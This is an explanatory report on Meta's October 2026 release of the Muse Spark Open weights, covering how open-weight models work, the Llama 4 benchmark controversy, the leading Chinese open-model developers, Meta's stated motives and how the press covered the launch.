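# Muse Spark Open and the US–China race in open-weight AI

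## What open-weight models are and how Chinese developers came to lead

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large language model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), presented it as a rival to the Chinese models that had dominated the open-weight field for the previous couple of years.

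### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, so anyone who has them has the model. The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far too much for an ordinary laptop, but they are still files that people can copy, keep and alter.

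The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text and get text back through an app or an API, the paid channel that other companies' software uses to call the model. The developer can change the price, replace the model or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download and gives up most of that control. Few users own machines that can hold a large model, so many use an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access. Several providers can sell the same model and compete on price.

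Developers and journalists often call these models "open source", but that is a stricter standard. An open-source system should be free to use for any purpose and come with what an outsider needs to study and modify it, though how much of the training process that includes is still in dispute. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American against confusing the two terms, because a developer can publish weights without disclosing the data behind them. Licences also differ. Some Chinese developers use the MIT licence, a short software licence that allows almost any use. In 2025, Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model on the condition that companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name in their product. Models released under either licence are open-weight, but neither licence includes information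 about what went into their training.

### How the models work

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. In the simplest design, the model uses every weight to process every token. Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 5% of its weights for any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters in total, of which 42 billion are active for each token.

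Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes the mechanism, which Meta was then using for the first time. Some layers of the Llama 4 Maverick model contain 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts, plus one shared block. Each token goes through the shared block and one of the experts, while the other 127 stay idle. All 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them, but the arithmetic per token depends on the 42 billion used for that token. A model of the same total size without experts would need roughly 19 times as much arithmetic per token. Developers can therefore publish models with hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters that are still affordable to run, and total parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a model costs to use.

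Most of the recent open models are built for agentic work, in which the model takes many steps with tools, for instance reading code, editing it, running it and correcting what fails. In its press release for Kimi K3, Moonshot promised a model that "can sustain long engineering sessions" with little human oversight (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Meta's demonstrations for Muse Spark Open included fixing bugs and adding features in an iPhone app, then building the whole app.

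Post-training follows the main training and shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses to do. For Llama 4, Meta first trained the model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the better attempts. It finished with light training on preferred and rejected answers. Post-training can change a model substantially without repeating the main training, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it.

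Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Meta did this with its own models, using Llama 4 Behemoth, a teacher model of nearly two trillion parameters, to supply training targets for the smaller Maverick. The practice is contentious when it happens between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

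### Llama as the early standard

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. In July 2024, a Chinese interviewer told Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the start-up DeepSeek, that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture and built applications on it. Liang did not dispute this. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called it a reasonable choice for anyone who wanted a product quickly, but estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running cost.

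By then DeepSeek had stopped copying. Its V2 model of May 2024 combined its own mixture-of-experts design with a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. The new attention cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in turn. At this point Liang reckoned that the best Chinese work needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign work, with one doubling due to weaker model structure and training and the other to less efficient use of data.

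DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, brought the company worldwide attention. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem step by step before answering. Meta did not have a reasoning model until April 2026.

### Llama 4 and its scores

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. They were its first mixture-of-experts models and came eleven months after DeepSeek's V2. Meta used DeepSeek V3 as one point of comparison, describing Maverick as similar in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters.

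Outside testers were less impressed. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the models did respectably on common benchmarks, though behind DeepSeek V3, and very poorly on long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens, but in a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, it got only 15.6% right. Maverick got 28.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. That may account for some of the early complaints, but the models' reputation did not recover. A year later, Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, wrote that critics had widely panned Llama 4 as a dud.

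The lasting damage came from Maverick's rating on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their prompt. The votes are combined into a rating. Meta's launch post gave Maverick a rating of 1417, which put it second, but attributed this to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. That version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoji, which voters tend to like. When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd.

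LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it changed its rules as a result. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule had specifically forbidden customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the freely available model scored differently. There is also some reason not to make too much of the number 32, since The Decoder noted that score differences between models on the site were often marginal, and that even an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used ones. Still, the experimental version fell only to fifth under an LMArena setting that tries to correct for length and formatting. Either the correction missed much of what the tuning did, or the two versions differed in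 more than style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a later audit of the site's data, also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before the launch, more than any other company, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision. Testing variants is ordinary engineering, but a developer that tests many and publishes the best result gains from luck as well as quality. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would still be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value.

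Critics also made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to the tests. Al-Dahle flatly denied it, and the LMArena evidence neither supports nor undermines the accusation. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he said he had had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms.

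He is a better source on what happened next inside the company. By his account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Wang, to run a new laboratory. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model. *Life After Llama* recorded the concern this caused among developers who had built projects on Llama. Meta, which had set the standard for open models, returned to open weights after a sixteen-month absence on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

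### The four Chinese developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang has explained his reasons for openness more fully than any of his Chinese competitors, and those reasons are only partly commercial. He said in 2024 that publishing models and papers "do not cost us anything", that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He saw the team as the company's lasting asset and promised not to switch to closed models.

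The hedge fund once paid for everything, but by May 2026 DeepSeek was raising 70 billion yuan, about $10 billion, from backers that included a Chinese state fund. Liang still told them that open-source research would come before commercial returns, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). That research is aimed at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a later investor meeting, in which Liang named business customers as the largest source of revenue. DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, so it earns nothing when a company runs one on its own machines. ChinaTalk concluded that these customers must be paying for the API. A free model can therefore still bring in paying customers, at least for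 a developer that also hosts it cheaply.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company founded in 2019 to commercialise research from Tsinghua University, and it makes the GLM models. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and had risen more than 2,000% by late June. Its stated mission is also AGI, and Zheng Qinkai, one of its technical leads, told RTHK (2026) that the company puts its resources into reaching the upper limit of intelligence. Z.ai presents openness as a matter of access. It advertised GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open", with no regional limits and "technical access without borders", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. By RTHK's account, the model appeared a day after Anthropic had disabled worldwide access to its most advanced models, which gave the slogan some force.

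Moonshot AI, also a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. *Kimi-K3* (2026), the company's page on Hugging Face, where most developers publish weights, describes K3 as part of a line of "open frontier models", but that phrase doesn't explain why Moonshot releases its weights. The company did not reply to Scientific American's request for comment. A shortage of computing capacity may be one motive. Within days of unveiling K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity.

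Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, based his explanation on that kind of shortage. US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. A laboratory that cannot serve every customer itself can publish the weights and let hosting companies run the model on machines they have already paid for. It loses some sales, but its model spreads much further, and it can still sell its own API and subscriptions. Chan did not think the controls fully explained the choice to publish weights. Liang's remarks support this view, since Liang called chip bans DeepSeek's real problem but never gave them as his reason for openness.

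Unlike the other three, Alibaba is a very large, established company, with businesses in online retail and cloud computing. Its Qwen models come in many sizes. Judging by what Alibaba sells, one likely incentive for releasing them openly is that developers who adopt Qwen for free may later rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Openness also suits the government's message. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing in AI.

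### From R1 to GLM-5.3

After R1, Chinese developers released new models in quick succession. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Zhipu introduced GLM-4.5 on 28 July. Shenzhen Government Online (2025) described that month's run of models as moving beyond chatbots to agents. The shift was real, although a government outlet has reason to promote it, and the following year Chinese developers made their strongest claims in agentic coding.

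Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, on 16 June 2026 (Çelebi, 2026, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance*). Zheng called it the first open model whose coding and agent performance was comparable to that of the leading closed models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the largest open model yet at 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

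Chinese developers do not always publish a model's weights as soon as they announce it. According to SiliconANGLE, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August as a post-training update on the same base as GLM-5.2, and at first offered it only to subscribers of its coding service, with the weights to come later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai delayed the weights because it judged that the model's skill at cybersecurity made publishing them risky. Nathan Lambert, an analyst who follows open models closely, dates the release to 18 August.

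American companies kept releasing open weights in these years. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia maintained its Nemotron family, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, one day before Kimi K3. But OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed and opened less capable ones, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released their flagship models. This difference explains much of the Chinese lead among open models, which is compatible with an American lead among closed ones. By October 2026 the gap in open weights had grown wide. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese open models that would have ranked above the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, Reflection's Beam.

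## What Meta said about the release and why

Muse Spark Open belongs to a line of models that Meta launched as closed in April 2026. Over the next six months, Alexandr Wang and Mark Zuckerberg explained their plans in interviews, posts and an essay. These statements are decent evidence of intent, since a company faces some consequences for breaking a public promise, but weaker evidence of motive, since executives choose which reasons to give. Read in order, they show Meta returning to open weights fairly quickly, but not with its best model.

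### From April to October

Zuckerberg had left room for closed models well before Muse Spark existed. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but withheld its architecture and code, though it hoped to open-source future versions (Quartz, 2026). Axios reported a firmer plan to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence, as reproduced in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*. Meta had switched to a closed model after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a New York Times report in Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*.

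In July Meta was still moving towards selling access, and released Muse Spark 1.1 with a paid API at $1.25 per million input tokens. Wang told Heath (2026), in *Why Meta is selling AI models now*, that Meta saw the API as a real business and that demand for tokens was "gigantic and growing very, very quickly". A company that wants to build an API business has a reason to keep its weights private, because any inference provider with a copy can sell the same model for less.

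Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 six days after Heath published that interview, and the debate in Washington over Chinese models intensified sharply. That month, more than 20 technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. On 28 July, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that the US government should not ban Chinese models, and set out his vision in the Wall Street Journal the same day, according to The American Conservative.

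Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again with closed weights, and promised on 10 August to open them. Patience (2026) drew attention to the five-day gap in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Meta can hardly have learned much about the model's safety in that time, so either it had already decided to open the weights when it launched the model, or it decided for reasons that had little to do with the model itself.

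Meta said it would open the weights for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It also released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, that people could download at once. Meta distilled this 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Releasing Muse Glimmer was a less serious commitment than opening Muse Spark 1.2. It cost Meta little in lost sales, because a model that fits on a laptop is no substitute for the one Meta sells through its API.

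The open release took more than nine weeks, and Meta kept releasing closed models in the meantime. On 2 September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it unveiled two more closed models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, which it described as rivals to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. It released Muse Spark Open three days later.

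Meta did not give a version number in the text of its October announcement, but the file name of the preview image begins "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Muse Spark Open is therefore probably the promised version of Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name. If so, Meta kept its promise late, when it had lost some of its value. In August, Nolan could describe Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market, but Meta had launched three newer models by the time anyone could download it.

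This delay also reconciles Meta's August promise to open its best model with Wang's October statement that the company would generally not open its most powerful ones. Both can hold if Meta publishes each model only after replacing it with a stronger closed one. It is unclear whether Meta has adopted this as a rule, since it has made only one such release and has been silent about Muse Spark 1.3.

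### Zuckerberg's August essay

Meta's fullest statement of its reasons is *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg signed and published on 10 August. Most of its roughly 6,500 words are about "personal superintelligence", by which Zuckerberg means a very capable assistant for every person, and about who should control it. Very little of the essay is about open models, although Nolan called it an argument for American open-source AI. Its commitment on them is cautious: Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

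He argues that no single AI can serve everyone, however carefully its makers train it, because people hold conflicting values. He says societies keep powerful people and institutions in check by setting other powerful people and institutions against them, and that nobody could check a few companies or governments if they held superintelligence. He concludes that the safest course is to spread it as widely as possible.

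Zuckerberg illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He argues the same about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would find and fix the security holes.

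The courtroom is a convenient example because both sides follow the same rules and a judge decides between them, but attack and defence are not always so well matched. Zuckerberg himself is less confident about biological weapons. He says there are few precedents, proposes tighter control of dangerous materials, and adds that if harmful cases begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A company can make that adjustment overnight if its model is closed, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied onto their own machines.

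Zuckerberg's argument supports wide access better than it supports open weights. Much of what he proposes is ordinary access, such as free products and low prices. Unlike a cheap service, open weights free users from depending on the company's goodwill. That matters in an essay about concentrated power, so it is odd that Zuckerberg says so little about it.

Some critics reject the goal itself. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favours tools that people can control. If superintelligent systems cannot be controlled, distributing more of them does not restore a balance of power among people. Zuckerberg answers that many competing systems would check one another, but he assumes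 in the essay that each would stay loyal to its owner.

### The case for fewer American barriers

BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) led with Zuckerberg's call for lower US barriers to open models, so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. He argues that competitors copy an innovation within months, which makes even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". On this view, a rule that delayed American releases by a single month could cause the United States to lose its position.

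He adds that foreign laboratories have an advantage in open models because American ones must comply with many additional restrictions on training data. He wants Washington to ease that burden and to protect distillation. He also opposes limits on the use of foreign open models, arguing that they would leave Americans with worse AI and push people towards a few closed providers. But he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories.

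Zuckerberg does not name the data restrictions or estimate their effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work under the same American rules, and their closed models have led the field. If those restrictions were the main obstacle, they should have held back the closed models too. The simpler explanation for the shortage of strong American open models is that the companies able to build them chose not to publish them. Meta was one of these companies from April to August 2026. Looser data rules might still help smaller American developers who want to publish, but they would not change the larger companies' choice.

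On distillation, Zuckerberg appeals to the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This suits a company that is trying to catch up, but it applies equally to Chinese developers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, according to Brookings. If Meta may learn freely from a rival's outputs, it is harder to object when Moonshot or DeepSeek does the same. Zuckerberg could reply that American laboratories lose more by not distilling than they gain by objecting, but that depends on whether Chinese developers would distil anyway, and he does not argue that they would.

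### What the announcement of 15 October contains

Meta's announcement is short and mostly technical. Meta clearly wanted readers to remember the phrase "most capable US open-weight model to date", which appears in the title, the opening sentence, the page description and the caption of the preview image. Meta also names about fifteen other companies as hosts, download sites or chipmakers, but does not mention China or any Chinese developer.

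Meta says it released the model because it believes people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, "including at home", and it spends several paragraphs on how two Apple desktop computers can run this one. That reason has no national element either. Meta also says "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but Muse Wonder had launched three days earlier, and the weights of Meta's own best model were not available to everyone.

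Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the best US open model, ahead of competitors such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. That could be true even if every leading Chinese model is stronger. Meta would presumably have claimed the best open model in the world if it had one, so the narrower wording allows readers to conclude that a foreign model is better. Test scores are needed to establish whether even the narrower claim is true.

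Meta's table of results compared Muse Spark Open directly with rivals including the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, according to ifeng's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says Meta's own figures showed Muse Spark Open ahead on some tests and behind both models on others. The Straits Times could therefore report that Meta claimed to rival leading Chinese developers and sometimes outperform them, although the announcement never says so explicitly. Zuckerberg's post on X was about how well the model ran on Apple's machines.

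Zuckerberg's August essay had followed the same pattern. It refers to China as a competitor in building infrastructure and to "foreign labs" with advantages in open models, but it names no Chinese company. Nolan's article named DeepSeek and Moonshot, which was reasonable because there was little doubt about which foreign labs Zuckerberg meant. Still, in its own documents Meta made a claim about American models and an argument about American policy. Its table and the press made the rivalry with particular Chinese companies explicit, and Wang made the national argument in interviews.

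### Why open models should be American

Wang told an interviewer at the time of the release that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that those models should come from the United States. ifeng prints the remark in Chinese, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, gives the same two points in paraphrase. They do not yet amount to a case for publishing Muse Spark Open. With the steps that Wang left unstated, and with Zuckerberg's essay as a guide to them, the argument is roughly this:

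1. Most of the world's AI will run on open models.
2. It matters a great deal which country those models come from, and the United States is the right one.
3. American companies can win those users by releasing good open models, even if they keep their best ones closed.
4. What the United States gains from this outweighs the help it gives to Chinese developers.

Wang's forecast about open models is bolder than Zuckerberg's, who wrote only that they would make up "a large percent" of global use. The best objection to it is Zuckerberg's own observation that people always want the most advanced models. If a two-month lead is worth as much as he says, many customers will keep paying for closed models that are two months ahead. But he added that some people want the most advanced model at a given cost, and Wang's forecast is most likely to hold for them. The companies behind the July letter, which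 Microsoft (2026) published, expected organisations to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and run efficient, specialised ones for everything else. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* likewise pointed to rising running costs and to businesses that want control of their models. Open models could well process most of the world's tokens while closed ones earn most of the money. Wang's forecast is hard to test because he gave neither a date nor a measure.

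Zuckerberg argues that the origin of open models matters because the leading systems should "encode our values, grow our economy, and advance national security", and he sees wide distribution as the way to achieve this. But national origin matters less for open models than for closed ones. A company in Brazil that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it without Moonshot's permission, and can retrain it if it dislikes the model's behaviour. Tiezhen Wang, who formerly led Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific work (and is not Meta's AI chief), goes further. In an interview summarised in Shopifreaks' *Ex-Hugging Face executive argues China’s open-source AI strategy could outflank closed labs* (2026), he described open models as collaborative rather than zero-sum. He noted that many US laboratories have adopted DeepSeek's approach to reinforcement learning, and that Chinese open models often run on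 American hardware.

It is also unclear whom the argument is meant to persuade. Eight days before Meta's release, Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Europeans who agree with him have no particular reason to prefer American models to Chinese ones, and may want neither.

Despite these objections, a country does gain some advantages when its developers make popular models, though more modest ones than Zuckerberg's language suggests. Most users never retrain a model, so they keep its maker's choices about what it refuses and how it answers political questions. The developer of a popular model also shapes the tools that others build, as Meta did with Llama.

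The weakest part of the case is the idea that good American open models will be enough to win users. Anyone can download the weights, so a developer choosing among open models has little reason to settle for the second best. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their flagship models, but Meta has said it generally will not publish its own. This can work only if Meta's second-best model matches the best Chinese one. A large enough American lead in closed models would make that possible, but Meta's own table did not show it in October. Anyone who took Wang's goal entirely seriously would press Meta to open Muse Wonder.

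One objection to releasing open weights is that it helps China. In a paper on how the US–China contest might look by 2028, Anthropic argues that America already has the advantage and that its main task is to avoid wasting it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Open weights are available in China as soon as they are released. Wang expects developers there to use Muse Spark Open and considers it a good thing when foreign users adopt the principles behind it, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

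Anthropic's objection applies only weakly to this release, because Chinese developers already had open models that were at least comparable. But an American open model good enough to draw users away from Kimi would also be good enough for Moonshot to learn from, so the objection will apply more strongly if Meta succeeds.

### Meta's commercial interest

Meta's range of models suggests a simpler, commercial motive. Developers often start small and scale up, and Meta now has a model for each stage. A programmer can try an idea with Muse Glimmer on a laptop and move to Muse Spark Open when the work gets harder. A business that needs more than Muse Spark Open offers is a potential customer for Meta's closed models. Anyone who has built a product around one Muse model has some reason to consider the next one up before a competitor's.

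Meta earns money most directly from the closed models at the top of that ladder, which are exclusive to it. Its announcement lists seven companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open, and they would compete with any paid service Meta offered for the same model. Opening one model and keeping a better one closed is therefore a coherent sales strategy, similar to a software company offering a free edition and a paid one. The risk is that a programmer who starts with Glimmer moves next to a competitor's model such as Kimi K3, particularly if it scores higher and costs little to run.

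Patience, an industry analyst, calls Meta's open models a distribution strategy for hardware the company does not control. The announcement's focus on Apple's desktop computers fits that view, since Meta sells no personal computers. Nolan suggests other motives that executives would be unlikely to volunteer, including reassuring investors after disappointing models and having a political argument for government support. These are inferences, but the timing gives them some support, because Meta published its essay, its policy requests and its first open model in over a year on the same day.

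### Why the strongest models stay closed

Wang said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" and gave two reasons, "safety and capabilities". The safety reason is presumably that anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals and Meta cannot take back a dangerous model, so releasing a more capable model is riskier. It is less clear what he meant by "capabilities". He may have meant that more capable models are more dangerous, which would make it part of the safety reason. He could equally have meant that Meta wants to keep its most capable technology for itself, which would be a commercial reason.

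Constantin noticed that Zuckerberg had said "close to the opposite" five weeks earlier, when he told the Sources podcast that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. In the August essay, Zuckerberg had written that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

The contradiction is partly one of wording. Zuckerberg complained about models that outsiders cannot use at all, but a company can offer a model as a paid service without publishing its weights. Meta launched Muse Wonder, so it did not keep the model for itself. Zuckerberg's essay also allowed that defenders would in some cases have more advanced models than everyone else. But it warned that restricting what individuals can access leads towards centralisation, and it dismissed other laboratories' appeals to responsibility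 and safety as rationalisations. Wang's safety reason is the same kind of appeal. Meta also published no benchmark results when it launched Muse Wonder, so outsiders could not judge how much more capable, or more dangerous, it was than the model whose weights Meta was willing to publish.

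## How the press and analysts described it

Outsiders had more information about Muse Spark Open than about Muse Wonder. Meta published a table of test results for it, and within hours Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had given it 39 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many test scores. Wang, Zuckerberg and Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, wrote about it on X. Most early coverage drew on this small amount of material, but the headlines ranged from calling the model a challenge to China to placing it outside the Chinese top six.

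### Headlines about rivalry

AFP's report, carried by The Straits Times, focused on China and opened with Meta's claim to rival leading Chinese developers and in some cases outperform them. AFP named Qwen, Kimi K3 and GLM as the frontrunners but printed no test scores, so readers could not tell where Meta's model won or lost. It printed Meta's assurance that the model excels at "complex software engineering" but left out that Meta's own table, as ifeng reported, put the model behind both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on long software engineering tasks. That is a serious omission for a model meant largely for coding. AFP was careful to attribute the claim to Meta, but everyone it quoted worked for Meta or Apple.

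In India, Deccan Chronicle ran AFP's report under the same headline, so the two papers count as a single source. Reuters seems to have opened differently. In ifeng's retelling, its report began with Meta giving developers more scope to download and adapt its technology, and mentioned no country.

The Decoder called the model Meta's answer to the main Chinese model families. A summary of its article, gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026), said the model performed at roughly the same level as its Chinese rivals and described it as trading blows with the strongest of them. That matches Meta's table, where the model scores higher than its rivals on some tests and lower on others. But Meta chose those tests, and the summary gave no scores and did not mention the Artificial Analysis index, on which the model was six points behind GLM-5.3.

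The word "answer" is also only half right. Meta promised the weights 25 days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so the decision to publish them may well have been a response to it. The model itself probably was not, since Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August and presumably began work on it well before anyone outside Moonshot had seen K3.

Tech.co, a business technology site, ran the boldest headline, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*. In the article, Mousicos (2026) wrote that the model could give the West "a significant leg-up", but also cited its index score of 39 and reported that it was ahead of several Western models and behind those of Z.ai and Moonshot. That ranking is the main evidence against the headline, though the article omits the size of the deficit and the Chinese models' lead in coding. It also calls Z.ai's model "GLM 5.5", which is almost certainly a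 slip. The other reports that give a version number for Z.ai's leading model have GLM-5.3, and a day after the article Lambert asked why Z.ai had been so quiet since releasing it in August.

The fullest of these English-language reports, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), did not mention China in its headline. It first compared the model with other American open models, in line with Meta's slogan. On JobBench, a test of agents, Meta reported 61.8 for its own model, 31.1 for Thinking Machines' Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Riley then wrote that Chinese open models were stronger at coding, but that Meta's model beat all of them on a test of tool use. The article's main omission is the Artificial Analysis score, so its readers saw only results that Meta had published.

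### How Chinese outlets covered it

The technology outlet Zhidx was the least impressed. In the headline of its 凤凰网 article, *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), it asked whether the strongest American open model would rank only seventh in China. Zhidx gave Artificial Analysis scores of 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 39 for Muse Spark Open. It also listed Kimi K3, Step 5 Preview and Ling-3.1-flash as ahead of Meta's model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as level with it. With five named Chinese models ahead and one tied, seventh place is right if DeepSeek is ranked above Muse Spark Open, or if another model that Zhidx did not name was also ahead.

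Zhidx was selective in the opposite direction from AFP. It acknowledged that Meta's model led on some tests of agents, knowledge and multimodal work, but gave no figures for them. It did give scores for three tests where Chinese models beat Meta's, including the software engineering test DeepSWE 1.1, on which Meta's model scored 60, GLM-5.3 scored 67 and Kimi K3 scored 68. The article's conclusion was milder than its headline. Zhidx wrote that Meta's model still trailed Chinese open models overall and on some coding tasks, and that its practical ability needed more independent testing.

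The report on ifeng, the website of the broadcaster Phoenix, was more balanced. Its headline put "strongest in America" in quotation marks and added that the model trailed Chinese models in some respects. The article listed two tests on which Meta's model beat every listed rival, and three kinds of work on which it lost to both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Phoenix credited Reuters for news of the release but may have made this comparison itself, since it reproduced Meta's full table. It quoted only Wang and did not mention the Artificial Analysis ranking.

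Other Chinese outlets wrote about what Meta had kept closed and ignored the national contest. The business news service Jiemian, in 新浪网's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026), led with Meta's decision to keep its most advanced technology closed. Wang had said that Meta would keep open-sourcing great models, which Jiemian paraphrased as a promise to keep opening slightly less capable ones. That is a reasonable inference from the rest of Wang's remarks, but much less flattering. IT Home, in 新浪网's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), kept Wang's positive wording, and its headline said both that Meta would not open-source its strongest model and that it would keep releasing excellent open ones.

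IT Home took much of its material from Constantin, whose headline called the released model "weaker". Constantin also argued that the European Union's AI Act, by exempting open-source models, rewards a company for opening one model while keeping another closed. Meta may not benefit from the exemption, though, since Lambert considers the model's licence "extremely not open-source" by the standards of the software world.

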